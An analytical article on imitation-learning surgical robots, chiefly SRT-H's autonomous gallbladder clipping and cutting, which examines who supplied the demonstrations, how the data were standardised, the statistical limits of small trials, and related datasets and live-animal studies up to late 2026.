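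The movement model receives only one instruction, either the correction if the flag is on or the next step if it is off. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments to predict about two seconds of movement. The robot carries out part of that sequence before the model predicts again.

Recordings of good performances don't show a robot how to correct its mistakes, which is one reason small errors can grow over a long task. The team therefore also collected recovery demonstrations, which make up about 28% of the recordings. In these, the demonstrator deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, such as beside the tissue it should have gripped, then corrected the error and finished the step. The idea resembles DAgger, except that people guess the robot's mistakes in advance instead of waiting for the robot to make them.

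Videos on the team's *SRT-H* (2025) project page show the robot recovering from errors during tests. In one, the clip applier reaches around both tubes at once. In another, it overshoots its target, and in a third, the gripper misses the gallbladder. Each time, the planner issues a correction and the robot continues.

The planner itself makes many mistakes. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the planner's accuracy at 97% for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for the correction, which it chooses from 18 options. The planner gives 20 rounds of instructions a minute, so if those figures held during an operation, about one flag a minute would be wrong. Most such errors probably waste only a few seconds, because another instruction soon follows.

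This approach works only for mistakes that the robot can undo. A clip applier that has reached around both tubes can back away if it has not yet closed, but no correction can rejoin a tube that the robot has cut in the wrong place. The project page describes the aim as recovering from "small, non-critical mistakes", and the demonstrations cover only mistakes that people anticipated and staged.

Kim and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of the system. One had no corrective instructions, one had no cameras on the instruments, one skipped a round of DAgger-style training for the planner, and one replaced the planner and movement model with a single model that turned images directly into movement. The team compared their success rates, speed and ability to recover, and concluded that separating the planner from the movement model improves recovery. All four versions kept the same demonstrators,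 so the comparison can't measure how much of the robot's success came from them.

### What eight successes can show

Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. The evidence about individual steps is stronger: if steps succeed or fail independently, 136 successes in a row suggest that each step works at least 97.3% of the time. But the robot would need a success rate of about 99.94% per step to finish all 17 steps in 99 operations out of 100. Showing that fewer than 1% of whole sequences fail would take about 370 operations without a failure.

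According to The Robot Report, the robot still succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dyes that altered the look of the tissue. Axel Krieger, the paper's senior author, called the result "a proof of concept".

In the paper's abstract, "without human intervention" means that nobody steered the robot. People still loaded the clips and swapped the tools, as a nurse would, and they had done the dissection beforehand. In *ImitateCholec*, the paper on the training data, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how each gallbladder in the data set was prepared until both tubes were clearly visible and the critical view of safety was complete.

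The robot therefore did not have to decide whether it was safe to cut. Trained surgeons agreed only modestly on that judgement when they looked at the Endoscapes images. The robot's instructions refer to the duct and the artery only as the "left tube" and the "right tube", which is enough when somebody has already established that neither is the common bile duct.

### Who the experts were

Press accounts suggested that the robot had learned from surgeons. Electronics360 reported that it watched videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons performing the tasks on pig cadavers. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* described the system as "trained on videos of surgeries" and performing like an expert surgeon. DeepLearning.AI's summary also called the demonstrators surgeons.

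Hansen and colleagues report instead that two research assistants without clinical jobs made the recordings, after a surgical resident with extensive experience in gallbladder removal trained them. The assistants controlled the robot from a console, and the system recorded video and the instruments' motion. The table shows what each assistant contributed.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
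|---|---|---|
| Gallbladders | 31 | 3 |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 12,303 | 885 |
| Recovery demonstrations | 4,892 | 263 |

One of the two assistants therefore supplied 93% of the ordinary demonstrations. A policy trained on the pooled data would mostly follow that assistant's habits wherever the two differed.

The totals are also smaller than they sound, because each demonstration is a single step of the operation and lasts about four seconds on average. The full dataset is roughly 20 hours of demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, with each step repeated about 23 times per gallbladder, not counting recoveries. It therefore contains many repetitions of a few movements on only 34 examples of anatomy.

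The demonstrations may still be good, since someone who has placed thousands of clips with the same robot may well do it more consistently than a surgeon new to the equipment. The team reviewed every recording to confirm that the step was complete and correctly executed, and rechecked the longest and shortest ones. But the paper describes no OSATS score or other rating of technique. The evidence for the assistants' skill is their training and those checks, and nobody has linked their way of working to patients' health.

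### Removing disagreement before it is recorded

Hansen and colleagues prevented most of the variation in their demonstrations, whereas methods such as ILEED accept mixed data and try to estimate each demonstrator's skill afterwards. The assistants saw the tissue through a virtual-reality headset, and the software drew a line where the tubes should lie and a box around each instrument's home position. A third robot arm held the gallbladder nearly upright, and the endoscope did not move. The steps always came in the same order.

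The team also left out about 10% of the tissues because their anatomy was unusual. In some, the artery crossed the duct, and in others it branched. All the remaining gallbladders had two tubes that could be separated.

Standardising the work in this way deals with several causes of disagreement. If everyone uses the same technique, the robot cannot learn a path midway between two equally good ones. The team has chosen the aim, so demonstrators do not pursue different aims. Differences in skill matter little when one person does nearly all the work, and that person's random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of repetitions. This also fits Mandlekar and colleagues' results, in which one experienced operator's data usually worked better than a mixed group's.

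Standardising the demonstrations does not remove a demonstrator's consistent habits. If the first assistant always placed clips slightly too close together, or if the resident had taught both assistants to do so, the recordings would contain almost no examples of correct spacing. A second resident from another hospital might have noticed the error, but standardising removes this useful kind of disagreement along with the unhelpful kinds.

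Somebody also has to choose the standard, and the best one for a robot may not be the best one for a surgeon. From the ninth gallbladder onwards, the team had the assistants pull the gallbladder's neck taut during the first grasp instead of while placing the first clip. They made the change to improve safety and the success of imitation learning. Demo-SCORE's results also suggest that the best technique may differ for robots and people, because the robot often failed with techniques that worked well for people.

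To keep the tissue intact through so many repetitions, the assistants mostly used clips that could not lock and stopped the scissors before they fully closed. They used a working clip or made a real cut only on the last repetition. The team then edited the motion data so that the scissors appeared to close at a steady rate. In most cutting demonstrations, the robot therefore copied a person's approach to the tube followed by a computer-generated cut.

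The recovery demonstrations restore some variation. In Hansen and colleagues' plots, ordinary demonstrations converge on similar paths, while the recoveries start in many places and spread out. This variation is probably more useful than what would come from recording more people's habits, because each recovery shows how to return to the standard path from an unusual position. It doesn't help with unusual anatomy, for which the standard path itself may be wrong.

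### The comparison with one surgeon

The SRT-H team made a preliminary comparison of the robot with an expert surgeon. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, the robot moved its instruments less than the surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The team had modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without actually clipping or cutting, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissues.

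Using the same tissues made the comparison fairer, because neither the robot nor the surgeon could get easier gallbladders. It also meant that the comparison produced no clipped or cut tubes to examine. Electronics360 reported that the robot's final results were comparable to a veteran surgeon's, but this comparison could not have shown that, because it did not test whether a clip would hold, whether bile would leak or whether the scissors would catch something behind the tube.

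The movement results are also hard to interpret. Smoothness is a doubtful measure of quality. If the team measured it by raw jerk, taking 41% longer over the same path would by itself cut the jerk by almost two-thirds. A shorter path could mean greater efficiency, but a surgeon may also lengthen the path to make the operation safer, by moving an instrument to check what lies behind a tube.

The robot may also have learned its economy of movement from its main demonstrator, who had repeated the same short movements thousands of times with guides on the screen. If that person already moved less than the surgeon did, a robot that copied them faithfully would too. To test whether the robot exceeded its demonstrators, the team would need to compare it with the two assistants, because the surgeon gave none of the demonstrations.

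Even if the robot had clearly outperformed this surgeon, the result would be weak evidence about surgeons in general, as with the single resident in the peg-transfer study. A stronger test would use several surgeons and working instruments. People who did not know who had operated could inspect the clips and measure the pressure at which each closed duct began to leak. The test would also need gallbladders with unusual anatomy, since surgeons have to operate on those too.

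### Collecting from fifty institutions

A robot for hospitals will eventually need examples from more than 34 standardised gallbladders. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach to ImitateCholec and pooled whatever data medical robotics groups were willing to share. Their collection combines 119 data sets from more than 50 institutions and 20 types of robot. It contains 780 hours of video with matching motion data, including 499 hours from operations on patients.

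The demonstrators range from expert surgeons to machine-learning researchers. Nelson and colleagues therefore include the operators' skill level in the standard description that comes with every data set. This is a sensible start, but the label applies to a whole data set, so users can't use it to tell good recordings from poor ones among hundreds of operations. "Expert surgeon" also covers the full range of skill that the Michigan raters found among established surgeons. The team's list of the main documented fields does not include patient outcomes.

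The team used the collection to train GR00T-H, a model that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. They weighted the recordings by source, not by the operator's skill. One company, CMR Surgical, had supplied 489 hours of real operations with its Versius robot, about four-fifths of the 601 hours used. To stop this source from dominating, the team capped it at 20% of training steps and sampled the other sources in proportion to their size. An hour from any other source therefore counted roughly 17 times as much as an hour of surgery with the Versius.

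That choice may have been right for teaching a model to work with many robots, but it means that researchers practising on silicone pads could influence the model more than surgeons operating on patients. A group with the same data could instead weight the recordings by operator skill and see whether the robot improves. One contributor, the Sano Centre for Computational Medicine in Poland, separated its simulated gallbladder operations into expert and non-expert recordings, including some non-expert failures, but GR00T-H's training left out simulated data.

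Nelson and colleagues also note that the right next action in a real operation depends on what has already happened, the patient's history and the surgeon's own preferences. In a model given only the current image, those preferences will appear as unexplained variation. Labels for the stage of the operation could help, but a program produced most of them, and it identified the stage correctly about 65% of the time on gallbladder operations held back for testing.

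GR00T-H performed better than models without this surgical training, but it was far from reliable. In a test of suturing on a silicone pad, it completed the whole sequence in 5 of 20 attempts, while three other models never did. With a third of the task-specific data, it succeeded about half the time on average, matching ACT trained on all of that data. The broad collection therefore seems to help a robot learn a new task.

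The team tested 29 suturing steps separately on pork belly, ten times each. GR00T-H succeeded 64% of the time on average. It picked up the needle every time, but it completed one thread-cutting step only twice in ten attempts and the other only three times. If the steps succeeded independently at the same rates in a full sequence, the ten steps the team singles out for lower performance would alone reduce the chance of finishing to about 1 in 4,500.

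Comparing this result with SRT-H's perfect score does not show that standardised data work better than varied data, because the tasks are too different. Suturing involves a flexible thread and a needle that passes from one instrument to the other, whereas clipping a prepared tube is a shorter and more repeatable movement. GR00T-H also received extra training on small, task-specific data sets before each test, so it too relied on focused demonstrations at the end of its training.

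Most of the recordings in Open-H-Embodiment show successful work. Nelson and colleagues want to add more failures because learned simulators need them. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested a one-camera version of SRT-H in a learned simulator and reports almost identical success there and on the real robot across nine trials of three gallbladder tasks. Nine trials are too few to show whether the simulator would predict a rare injury.

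### Learning from video without motion data

Hospitals have far more surgical video than motion data, because ordinary keyhole instruments don't record their movements and manufacturers restrict access to the data from their robots. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated how instruments moved in surgical videos by using software to fit a computer model of the instrument to each frame. They then trained robots on a mixture of these videos and demonstrations with accurate motion data, which people had recorded on artificial models.

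The estimated positions were wrong by 6.3 mm on average for a needle holder and 9.5 mm for scissors. The robot learns from the change in position between one frame and the next, so an instrument that always appears 9 mm too far to the left still has the right movement. Errors that change from frame to frame do more harm, so the team penalised sudden jumps to reduce them.

The table shows how many times in 20 attempts each of three models cut the correct part of a clipped tube. π0 is an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. In the abnormal tissue, the duct and artery were in swapped positions or not fully dissected.

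| Model | Training data | Artificial gallbladder | Normal pig tissue | Abnormal pig tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Artificial only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT | With video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0 | Artificial only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | With video | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | Artificial only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H | With video | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Adding video raised average success on normal tissue from 12% to 53%. Without the video, GR00T-H succeeded on only 4 of 20 attempts with real tissue. The model had first learned from hundreds of hours of surgery, but that did not make up for doing its final training on an artificial gallbladder.

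Even the best models succeeded only half the time on abnormal tissue, which suggests a weakness that ImitateCholec's exclusions might hide. Unlike SRT-H, these models had no planner to correct them, so SRT-H might have done better. But a test on eight gallbladders can easily miss the problem. If 10% of gallbladders are abnormal, eight chosen at random will include no abnormal ones 43% of the time, and a team that applies the same exclusions to its test tissues will never test an abnormal one.

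The gallbladder videos in this experiment came from ImitateCholec and recorded the two research assistants working on pig tissue, so the result does not show that a robot can learn to cut from recordings of surgeons operating on patients. For a second task, picking up a needle, the team used other collections, including one from prostate operations. Average success rose by 29 percentage points on pig liver and gallbladder and by 14 points on chicken breast with fake blood. In a separate comparison, the team instead doubled the number of demonstrations on the artificial pad, which did not improve success on either kind of tissue.

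Chen and colleagues also tested whether the estimated movements mattered or just the sight of real tissue, by training versions with every movement in the needle videos set to zero. Average success on tissue rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 16.7 points when the videos had estimated movements. The difference probably overstates the value of the estimates, because labelling the videos with zeros teaches a robot to stay still when it sees tissue. But the result still shows that a robot can benefit from labels with errors of several millimetres.

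The training method did not account for the quality of the surgery in the videos. A clumsy needle pick-up would count as much as a skilled one if the software could track the instrument. This may not matter much for picking up a needle, but it would matter more for dissection, where bad technique can look almost the same as good technique.

### From hand-held instruments to live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded motion from ordinary keyhole surgery by attaching a small sensor unit to the shaft of each hand-held instrument. They recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits. The recordings show the surgeon's own movements with familiar tools, without a robot in between.

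The team started with 1,003 recordings from four rabbits. They dropped 135 that had poor sensor data or were not part of the procedure, and 19 more that had missing labels or streams that ended early. That left 849 demonstrations lasting 135 minutes in total. The team did not filter recordings by how well the surgeon had operated. As with ImitateCholec, most recordings were rehearsals, and the surgeon divided the appendix with electric current only in the final recording from each animal.

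Sensor delays were as harmful as a bad demonstrator. In an early version of the device, measurements of the instrument's depth arrived about a third of a second later than measurements of its angle, so the recordings showed a movement that the surgeon had never made. When the team trained the simulated robot on these recordings without correcting the delay, it lifted the appendix safely in 19% of attempts, compared with 81% after the correction. More recordings would not have helped, because they would all have had the same delay.

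The uncorrected policy nevertheless predicted the recorded movements better. Yee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they let training adjust more of the image-processing network. The prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulated attempts that put too much strain on the instrument's entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 attempts, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. A designer who selected the policy that best matched the demonstrations would therefore have ended up with one of the least safe.

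The team then tested the robot on four other live rabbits. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and told the robot by keypress which phase of the operation it was in. In three animals, the policy did the rest, from gripping the appendix to cutting it with electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, a safety limit stopped it before the policy could act, and the team finished the operation by hand.

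The surgeon's keypresses were essential because the program that should have recognised the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the four phases. SRT-H's planner shows that a robot can handle this kind of decision on prepared tissue with a fixed camera, but the rabbit experiment shows that a program can fail badly at it when the images change.

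Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four rabbits survived the week after surgery, and the team found no obvious abnormality. Survival is a more meaningful outcome than smoothness or the time taken, but three animals are weak evidence of safety. Even if 70% of operations caused serious complications, three rabbits could stay healthy by chance. The experiment also had no comparison group of animals operated on by a surgeon alone.

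Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. They found that training first on dead rabbits did not help the policy pass their checks once it had live recordings, and clearly lowered its prediction error only when live recordings were scarce. This supports collecting data in the operating room, but it doesn't prove that a policy trained only on dead tissue would fail in a live animal. Whether such a policy would fail is still an important question for SRT-H, which learned from tissue that neither bled nor moved with breathing.

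### Surgical autonomy in late 2026

By late 2026, robots had performed parts of several operations on live animals. Yee and colleagues cite earlier systems that joined sections of bowel using movement plans that engineers wrote, and others that learned in simulation to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips. In November 2026, Johns Hopkins computer scientist Mathias Unberath showed an example of a robot doing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026).

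Robots have also assisted throughout a whole operation, in a more limited role. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a robot control the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. The robot used a model of where surgeons look, based on eye tracking, and rules drawn from expert assistants. The team reports that it provided a steadier and more useful view than human assistants did. Camera work is a sensible place to begin because a surgeon can notice and correct a bad view before it harms anyone.

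Some reports of robot surgery describe no autonomy. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) covered an experiment in which surgeons reportedly controlled the robots remotely.

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, Nordqvist wrote in September 2026 in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, classes most commercial surgical robots at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Nelson and colleagues place surgical robots at Level 1, robot assistance, but agree that the robots depend almost entirely on a person at the controls.

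Some machines already carry out precisely planned movements on patients, and Unberath gave examples from eye surgery and orthopaedics. Engineers can test such a machine by measuring how accurately and consistently it follows the plan. But a robot that chooses its next movement needs testing across the range of anatomy and operating rooms it might encounter, including the crossed and branching arteries that Hansen and colleagues left out.
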